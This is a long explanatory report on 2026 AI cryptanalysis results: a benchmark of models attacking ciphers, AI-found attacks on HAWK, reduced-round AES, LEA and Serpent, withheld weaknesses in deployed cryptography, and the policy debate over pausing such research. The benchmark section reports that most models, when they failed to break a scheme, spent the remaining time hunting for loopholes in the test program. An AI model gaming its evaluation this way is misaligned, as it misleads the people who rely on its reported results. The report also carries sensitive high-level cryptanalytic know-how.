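|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |

GLM-5.2 scored lowest of the five models but is the only one that anyone can download. Fluri and colleagues could not test two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the work.

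The Tier 1 scores probably overstate the models' ability, since the attacks were already public and the models may have memorized them. On one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it "must work from first principles". The Korean signature scheme AIMer offers a partial check, because researchers published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. Some models recovered the secret by a simpler method with plenty of data, but none found the published method or succeeded with as little data as it needs.

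Most of the full-strength results in Tier 2 are also less impressive than they look. Together, the five models broke 14 schemes, but ten of the breaks exploited a programming mistake in the designers' sample code and two exploited a gap in the written specification. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

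Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack that recovers the full 128-bit key of SpoC-128, a version of the authenticated cipher SpoC from the NIST competition that Ascon won. SpoC normally scrambles its internal state at the start, but SpoC-128 skips this step if there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. An attacker can work out the internal state by comparing the output for an empty message with the output for a short one. The scrambling is reversible, so the attacker can then work backwards to the key. Earlier public attacks worked only on weakened versions of SpoC, or needed a lot of data against a smaller version.

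KINDI is a lattice-based method for agreeing on keys. In many schemes of this type, the recipient decrypts a message, encrypts it again and checks that the result matches what arrived. This stops an attacker from learning the private key by sending slightly altered messages. KINDI's designers left out the check to save time, relying on a proof that only one encrypted message could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong, since small alterations to a message can leave the shared key unchanged. It then used the recipient's reactions to altered messages to recover the private key.

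Mythos 5 broke more schemes with 16 hours per task than with two, reaching 47 of the 49 in Tier 1 and 75 in Tier 2. In most of the newly solved tasks, the shorter run had already found the weakness but had not finished a working program. One of them was SIKE, which the model broke with the known attack after 8.9 hours. When they could not break a full-strength scheme, most models spent the remaining time looking for loopholes in the test program. The exception was Opus 4.8, which usually tried a real attack and then reported that it had failed.

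The Schneier on Security post *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) described these results as early but worth watching. It wrongly credited the benchmark with producing the attacks on HAWK and AES. Anthropic found those attacks in separate experiments, using Mythos Preview rather than Mythos 5.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK had been doing well until then. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the schemes still under consideration, and it was the only lattice-based one. It offered small signatures and fast signing.

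HAWK takes the simplest possible lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and describes it in a deliberately awkward way. On a sheet of graph paper, for example, a person can reach every grid point by combining the steps (2, 1) and (5, 3). The steps are the private key. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and the number 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13, which fixes the angle between them. To undo the disguise, an attacker looks for combinations of x first steps and y second steps that have length 1, which means solving

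5x² + 26xy + 34y² = 1.

One solution is x = 3, y = −1, and another is x = −5, y = 2. These are two sides of a grid square, and the attacker can use them to construct a key that works as well as the original. This takes a few minutes by hand in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions, where finding such short steps is extremely hard.

The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice, a movement that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does with graph paper. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious from the public key and do no harm. In 2025 Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that anyone who found another symmetry could recover the private key by solving a smaller lattice problem. They did not settle whether an attacker could find one.

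Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that HAWK packs its coordinates into sums of powers of one special number. Replacing that number with its negative flips the sign of every odd power and leaves the even powers unchanged. Earlier attacks on similar schemes used a different reversal of this kind. With the new one, the attacker can use the public key to construct a second lattice with half as many dimensions, in which the useful symmetry is one of the shortest steps. The hardest part of the search then needs only about half the dimensions that HAWK's designers expected.

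| Version | Search dimension, before and after | Cost before | Cost after, proven method | Cost after, heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Anthropic said the attack halves HAWK's key strength. That matches the heuristic estimates, but by the proven method HAWK-512 loses only 42 of its 150 bits of security. For HAWK-256, the practice size, Anthropic announced a drop from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, though the paper puts the older figure at 2⁶². Both the old and new figures are for a single search in a simplified model. Counted in individual logic gates, the work falls from 2⁷⁴ to 2⁵², which helps explain why the real attack takes hours. Straznickas and Weis ran it on two HAWK-256 keys, using a 96-core server, and recovered both.

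The person directing the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The human advice was mostly about keeping track of ideas and choosing software for the checks. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the model's usage rates.

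Specialists had come close. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent says only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counts three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded. On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary posted a different attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026). They had presumably been working on it for some time. For HAWK-512, their attack requires searches in 385 dimensions, compared with 513 for an earlier method by Ducas and 257 for Anthropic's.

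Cong Ling of Imperial College London, who had worked on two other attacks on HAWK, told NIST's mailing list that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Ducas was more cautious and said that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. The model found in 60 hours what several specialists had been looking for, but they had built most of the tools it used, including the method for getting from the symmetry to the key. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well AI would do on problems where such tools don't yet exist.

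### Seven rounds of AES, and other ciphers

The AES result improves a type of attack called meet-in-the-middle. Suppose someone encrypts a message twice, with two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2¹¹² attempts. But an attacker who knows the message can encrypt it with every possible first key and store the results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the final output with every possible second key and looks for a match in the table. This takes about 2⁵⁷ steps and a lot of storage.

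Meet-in-the-middle attacks on 7-round AES are more complicated, but they also rely on a huge table. At one stage of the earlier attack, from 2013, the attacker had to try all 256 values of an unknown byte, computing a fingerprint for each and looking it up. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it called the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for every value of the byte, so the attacker doesn't need to guess it. Similarly, adding an unknown constant to every number in a list doesn't change the differences between the numbers. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings, and the finished attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, depending on how one measures the time.

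The attack is still far from practical. Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering, puts the work at 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, which would take about 20 billion years at a billion per second. The victim would also have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks, which takes about 65,000 times as many operations, so speeding up the attacker's share of the work makes no practical difference.

The researchers had trouble getting the model to try. Its first runs on AES ended with messages such as "there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas. Once the target was seven rounds, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts. He or she told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, refused its request to switch ciphers, and finally repeated that the aim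 was hard findings. Three days later the model had the main idea, and it refined the attack over the next few days. In total it produced about a billion tokens (words or parts of words).

These prompts contained no cryptography, but they mattered because the model had been ready to give up or change the subject. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) also notes that the researchers chose AES and built the system in which the model worked. Anthropic (2026) published a record of the model's work, which begins with a survey of the task and earlier attacks.

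Two smaller results reduced the data and computation needed for an attack far more. LEA is a cipher for low-power devices and part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where published attacks had needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions. Anthropic announced both results before it had finished analyzing them, and was still working out why some LEA keys are harder to recover than others. It also reported less than tenfold improvements to attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

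No deployed system had to change. The attacks on AES, LEA and Serpent work only on versions with 3, 11 and 26 fewer rounds than the full ciphers, and the SpoC and KINDI designs had already lost their competitions. HAWK was only a candidate. Straznickas and Weis explain that the attack on it does not carry over to Falcon, a related lattice-based signature scheme that NIST is standardizing. *Beyond LWE* (2026) adds that the attack exploits HAWK's extra algebraic structure and does not solve the general problem of recognising a disguised lattice.

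### Checking the results

Anyone can test the HAWK attack, even without understanding the mathematics, by generating a key pair, running the published program on the public key, and checking whether the recovered key produces valid signatures. The LEA attack also runs from start to finish, which is why Anthropic was confident in it early on.

Nobody can run the AES attack, so a reader has to check it by following the argument, adding up the operations in every stage and making sure that the total leaves out no extra work. The model took about a week to find the attack, while two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to learn the subject, check the claims and write the paper. Green remains unsure how real the speed-up is, since nobody can measure it and the details might reduce it.

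Human researchers also publish attacks that fail this kind of check. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a method that would have broken HAWK completely, in time that grew only moderately with key size. The method relied on four assumptions about numbers that the researchers had not yet tested. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with two commercial language models and a few hundred prompts. On a toy version of HAWK with n = 8, one crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials. At n = 16, it failed in all 51 trials. The number of possibilities behind that step grew about 360-fold when n doubled, far too fast for the method to work at full size.

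Language models therefore make some checks much quicker, especially when researchers can run a small version of the attack. But Green warns that the models are even better at producing results that look real and aren't. One remedy is a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer can't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant, so an expert often has to read the theorem's statement. Saarinen notes that some cryptography conference papers now run to 80 pages, 50 of which reviewers don't have to read, and expects conferences to start asking for machine-checkable proofs.

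Anthropic expects the shortage of human checkers to get worse. Software companies already struggle to handle all the bugs that language models find, and Anthropic predicts that academic cryptography will have the same problem. For now, the shortage affects journals more than attackers, because criminals can use a working attack without having it reviewed.

### Which ciphers are most exposed

Green considers the HAWK result more important than the AES result, which he calls a small step that is interesting mainly for its techniques. The HAWK work applied known tools more thoroughly and used no new mathematics. He thinks language models are best at this sort of work.

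Green also thinks public-key schemes are more exposed than symmetric ciphers. The designer of a symmetric cipher can combine many messy operations that are quick to perform and hard to untangle. A public-key scheme needs one of the few tidy mathematical structures that provide a trapdoor, and he argues that too few people have studied these structures to rule out undiscovered good attacks. He is especially wary of newer areas, including lattices and schemes based on error-correcting codes.

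Later work fits this view. Saarinen used AI experiments to develop an attack on practice puzzles for McEliece, a code-based encryption scheme. The attack solved three puzzles in three to six minutes each on a laptop. Each puzzle is labelled with its difficulty under a crude brute-force method. These three were labelled 240 to 252, while the hardest puzzle anyone had solved by the contest's 2024 deadline was labelled 83. But the attack works only for particular settings and does not break the standardized version, Classic McEliece. Claude has also found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattices behind ML-KEM, though The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes the attack as far from practical.

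A cipher's type seems to matter, and so does how much it has been studied. LEA and AES are both symmetric, but cryptanalysts have studied AES far more. The model made a 13-round attack on LEA practical, while on AES it only reduced the work for an infeasible attack by a few bits. Anthropic expects to find weaknesses in the many lesser-known ciphers that have had little expert review.

Green thinks the timing is fortunate because the world is in the middle of replacing its public-key cryptography. Designers can still easily drop a weak scheme, as HAWK's designers soon did.

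### Disclosure and the end of HAWK's candidacy

Besides telling HAWK's designers in June, Anthropic gave advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners and discussed the implications with them. The designers reviewed the HAWK paper, and their comments helped Straznickas and Weis credit earlier research for parts of the attack. Straznickas and Weis say working with AI makes such credit harder to assign, presumably because a model's output doesn't reliably show where an idea came from.

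After the attack appeared on NIST's mailing list, a cryptographer replied within about five hours that it had been independently verified, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the original post (Qtonic Quantum, 2026). The designers had already known about the attack for weeks.

HAWK had no users, so delaying publication protected no one, but it gave the designers time to check the attack and did little harm. Saarinen and others kept studying HAWK in the meantime, probably without knowing that a better attack existed.

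NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn, leaving eight candidates, none based on lattices. Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK can still be secure, but not while staying efficient enough to compete. Restoring the lost security would require roughly doubling its key size. He said the team had knowingly pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far", and could now study the underlying ideas without the pressure of a competition.

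Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a working attack on a system already in use. It wrote that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry, and that it hoped its results would start the discussion.

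## The withheld findings of November and December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods. On 30 November, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, one of which describes a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The lattice papers are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses, but many people confused them.

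| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Lattice problems behind two post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography that now protects the internet |
| Announced | 30 November | 2 December, with more on 5 December |
| Method | Published | Withheld |
| Immediate threat | None, according to outside reviewers | None to the public, according to the companies |

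### Rumours and a review group

Anthropic showed the lattice papers to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. Rumours of a breakthrough spread during those two weeks, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Some people on social media claimed without evidence that AI had broken a widely used type of encryption. It isn't clear whether the rumours came from the lattice papers, the withheld findings or both. On 28 November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

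News of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), came out the next day. CIRG reviews new attacks and advises on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and prepare for future breaks. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutes and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They include Matthew Green, who commented on the July attacks, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both standards that the quantum attack concerns.

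Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced CIRG but stressed that it was independent of the company. At its launch, the group did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

The title of the main lattice paper leaked before publication. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had received a briefing, posted a hash of it on X. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and a good one is practically impossible to reverse, so Hoskinson could later prove that he had known the title without revealing it in the meantime. But people can still guess the text and check whether the hash of their guess matches. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Michael DeBono used two language models to guess plausible titles until one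 matched.

### The quantum attack on lattices

The attack concerns ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, its counterpart for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices. Describing an ordinary lattice in hundreds of dimensions takes a very large table of numbers. In a structured lattice, the table consists of blocks in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place with one sign changed. A block of 256 rows and 256 columns contains 65,536 numbers, but its first row of 256 is enough to rebuild it. The repetition makes keys much smaller but also gives attackers a pattern to try to exploit.

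Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the most practical attacks on these schemes don't use the pattern. Anthropic's attack exploits the pattern but would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. An internal research version of Claude found the method. Anthropic released the proofs in Lean and used AI models to check that the formal statements matched the papers.

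The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. As the blocks get bigger, its running time grows much more slowly than the exponential rate cryptographers had expected, though still faster than any fixed power of the block size. An attack with slower growth can still take too long at the sizes people use. In an invented example with n rows in a block, Method A takes 2ⁿ operations and Method B takes 2^(16d²), where d is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to n (8 for a block of 256).

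| Rows in a block | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

Method B is better for huge blocks but much worse for small ones. Anthropic's attack has the same problem. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of 256, and their designers increase security by adding blocks instead of enlarging them. The computation needed for the attack rises very steeply with the number of blocks.

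CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic", computer scientists' term for methods that outperform others only on impossibly large problems. With help from AI models, the group tried to make the attack more efficient, then estimated how many operations it would need. Even for the smallest versions of the two standards, and with assumptions that favoured the attacker, the attack needed far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks on the same standards need vastly fewer operations, but still far too many to be feasible.

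Before the paper came out, Aaronson knew only its title and some second-hand information. He wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he added that the attack seemed impractical. After publication, he updated his post to say that the resources the attack needs depend strongly on the number of blocks. Tsai quotes this update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), and also quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic had less "long-term confidence" in the two standards than before.

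That loss of confidence is reasonable. The attack shows that the structure can help an attacker, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the method soon. Nobody yet knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation it needs at the sizes in use. CIRG also mentions a separate line of recent attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers in only slightly less than exponential time. They follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are.

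According to CIRG, Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for schemes based on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers less structure to exploit. Anthropic also reported finding no quantum attacks on those schemes better than those already known, and no better attacks with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked for attacks, so CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

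CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work than the new attack requires. It recommended using the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also urged NIST to standardise a wider variety of public-key schemes, including less efficient ones.

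Some of CIRG's members have built their careers on lattices, which gives them both the expertise to judge the attack and a reason to hope it fails. But the papers are public, so other cryptographers can check the estimate. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) reached the same conclusion. Ryan advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change was more likely to expose their data.

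### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems include the government's classified and military networks. NSA officials wrote that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current cryptography. The officials called these findings, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a significant threat, but did not name the affected systems or give details of the findings.

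The agency told organisations to list all the cryptography they depend on and replace the parts most at risk first. It was especially concerned about signature checks built into hardware. Many devices check a signature before accepting new firmware, the software that controls the device. If the check is fixed in the chip, the owner may have to replace the device to change it. The agency therefore wanted organisations to ask for quantum-resistant checks before buying equipment.

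On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA. After consulting the companies, the three agencies assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". This wording does not rule out a later or limited threat. They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly because AI was improving so fast.

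Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice that night. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and doesn't mention the discoveries. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had responded to the lattice papers by repeating its advice to plan and carry out a move to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, British officials confirmed that another, undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use, but said it posed "no immediate threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes their remarks from The Register.

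### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a software update that corrects a programming mistake would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies also confirmed that these were the discoveries the government had referred to on 2 December, and that they were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

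The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, the names of the affected schemes, or whether both had found the same weaknesses. Access to the findings is restricted, and the companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

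Outsiders cannot tell from this how serious the weaknesses are, because cryptographers use "weakness" for anything from the loss of a few bits of security to a practical break. Outsiders could test the attack on HAWK themselves, but here they have to rely on two companies and a few governments. All of them have an interest in preventing panic, but they also urged a costly and difficult upgrade, which they would be unlikely to do over something trivial.

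Although the details are being withheld, other researchers now know that some cryptography in use has a mathematical weakness, and that at least two organisations found one with the help of AI. During the long silence about differential cryptanalysis, outside researchers did not know there was something to find.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information could answer that. Soghoian argues that if the NSA did know, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive upgrade.

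### Mixed messages

In the days after the NSA's notice, people who might have known more described its urgency very differently. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and told readers on X not to ignore the warning, calling it "a big deal". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advice, and that moving to post-quantum cryptography was a strategic priority, not an emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

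Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to. On 1 December Cloudflare published its reassurance about post-quantum cryptography, and a day later its chief executive warned people about older systems. Someone who thought both statements were about the same discovery would have concluded that the company had changed its mind.

NIST did not comment until late on 3 December, when it said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian complained that the agency named no schemes and seemed to be discussing only the published lattice work. He also wrote that many cryptographers who could have explained the situation were silent, and that he understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret.

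Withholding the details did not stop other people from guessing which schemes were affected. They based their guesses partly on the wording of the official guidance, and readers had no good way to tell a guess from an informed hint.

Some cryptocurrency holders may have acted on the news. According to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes, the owner or owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each to newer types of address on 3 December, within hours of a US government warning. The timing suggests a connection, but they may have had another reason.

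### Why recorded data makes delay costly

Organisations should act immediately even if there is no immediate threat, partly because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a practical attack becomes available. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. Upgrading protects later messages but not those an attacker has already copied.

Suppose that an attack on an older system becomes practical B years from now, and that a message has to stay secret for S years. A message sent t years from now is at risk if

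t + S > B.

If a hospital needs to keep its records secret for 10 years and the attack is 12 years away, it can safely use the old system for two more years. If it takes five years to upgrade, an attacker could eventually read three years' worth of its messages while they still need to be secret.

Now suppose a new discovery means the attack is only nine years away. Every message the hospital sends on the old system from today is at risk, as is everything it sent during the past year. The hospital can no longer avoid the problem completely, but the sooner it switches, the less data will be exposed. The real value of B is unknown, which is a reason not to wait for more certainty. Data that is useless within a week, such as a one-time login code, is much less of a concern.

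Signatures are different, because an attacker gains little from recording them. A forged signature is useful only if some device or program still accepts the old scheme when the attacker makes the forgery, so designers have put more effort into replacing methods for agreeing on keys. But a car or industrial machine that checks signatures in hardware may stay in use for decades, so manufacturers also need to choose the right scheme well before an attack becomes practical.

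### New timetables

The United States was already trying to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on protecting the country from advanced cryptographic attacks. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, had a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), less than a month after the agency issued its notice.

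In its 3 December statement, NIST told organisations to speed up their plans aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It is reviewing whether its older standards are still adequate and will soon publish an earlier timetable for phasing them out. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to upgrade their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

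Most browsers and web servers support ML-KEM, which protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, usually in combination with an older method. Ryan found that ML-DSA was less common, although some systems had begun using it to sign software and certificates, the files that prove a website's identity.

Moving faster is also risky, because a badly tested change could shut down a service that no attacker could yet break into. Soghoian compares the task to the repairs companies made before 2000 to stop date errors from crashing their computers, but this time without the years of planning and testing. CIRG recommends building systems so that operators can quickly replace any one scheme, which would also help if someone later improves the attack on ML-KEM.

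## Whether to restrict or open AI research on breaking ciphers

Governments and AI companies agreed in December 2026 that organisations should replace their older cryptography quickly. They had not settled whether AI companies should keep looking for weaknesses, or who should hear first about any they find. The NSA had reportedly asked three companies to stop looking, and was considering further restrictions.

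### What the NSA has asked for and what it is considering

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed only their own measures. Their joint statement, which Anthropic published on 5 December, describes restricted access to the findings and new safeguards on their models, but does not mention a pause in research.

The evidence that the NSA sought a pause comes from news reports with unnamed sources. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

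VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had.

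A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), went further, citing two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused their cryptography research. Google's almost stopped in November, and one of the two people said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. It isn't clear exactly what the pause covers. Anthropic still published its lattice papers on 30 November, though it may have finished that work earlier.

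According to Reuters, the NSA is considering whether to require a US security clearance for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. It may also want AI companies to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and to give the agency a first look at any significant finding. The NSA has shown these proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

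A "first look" rule might only require a company to tell the NSA about a finding a week before it tells anyone else, which would be a small burden. But the rule would amount to a veto if the agency could then hold the finding for as long as it liked. The voluntary scheme of 1981 was much weaker than either version, since journals received papers at the same time as the NSA and authors could ignore the agency's advice. A compulsory veto would revive the question of prior restraint, which the courts never finally settled in Bernstein's case.

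Some control may already exist. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He doesn't name the models or explain the decisions. An informal system like this can work quickly, but outsiders can't challenge decisions they don't know about.

### Reasons for restricting the research

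According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A description of a mathematical attack may fill only a few pages, so an intruder could copy it in seconds. The companies would avoid this risk by not doing the research.

But a pause doesn't protect the companies' existing findings. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone could steal an AI model and use it to break encryption. The companies are also still training better models, which will probably be better at breaking ciphers even if nobody at the companies asks them to try.

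Recorded traffic is a reason to keep the details of an attack secret, whether or not the research continues. After a company fixes an ordinary software flaw, publishing the flaw does little harm to customers who have installed the update. With encryption, an attacker may have stored messages from before the upgrade. If an organisation finishes upgrading M years from now and its messages have to stay secret for S years, then publishing a practical attack can expose them until

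M + S years from now.

A hospital that needs five years to upgrade and has to protect its records for ten needs 15 years in total, almost as long as the DES team kept its secret. Signatures don't have this problem once every device stops accepting the old scheme.

Not everything can be upgraded in time, or at all. The exceptions include cars and machines with signature checks built into their chips, and cryptocurrency coins whose owners have died or lost their keys. Only an owner can protect coins by moving them to a new type of address, so a published attack on the old signatures could let anyone take the abandoned ones. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) suggest that policymakers may have to deal with such coins separately.

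Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to take charge of decisions about code-breaking research. Mowshowitz also supports letting the government decide, and estimates that halting the work at the three companies gains between a few months and a year or two. That is enough time for a well-run company to upgrade its most important systems, but not for a car maker to replace its cars.

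### Reasons for continuing it

Shafi Goldwasser, whose early work helped define what a secure cipher is, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose threats to systems in use responsibly. But she argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement while both had paused their own research, according to Reuters.

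Her argument supports looking for attacks, but doesn't by itself support publishing them. Publication spares capable adversaries the work of finding an attack and makes it available to any criminal who can run a program.

A pause also affects the algorithms meant to replace current ones. Altman pointed out, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that people who design new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks can probably be adapted to older algorithms. A company therefore can't easily stop studying the old systems while it tests the new ones. The government is telling everyone to move to post-quantum standards, some of which have had only a few years of public scrutiny, so this is a bad time to stop testing them. The review group CIRG had also just asked AI companies to report which systems had withstood their attacks, and a company that has stopped attacking has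 no new results to report.

Requiring clearances would cause further problems. US AI companies employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the work for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that the government could bar some foreign cryptographers from reading their own work by classifying it. The specialists who came closest to finding the attack on HAWK before Anthropic did included researchers in the Netherlands, France and Britain, so a clearance requirement would exclude many of the people best able to check a result.

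### An agency that also breaks codes

A weakness in a widely used cipher endangers the American communications that the NSA protects, but it could also help the agency read foreign ones. If the agency sees every finding first, it could use a weakness for a while before letting the company warn people.

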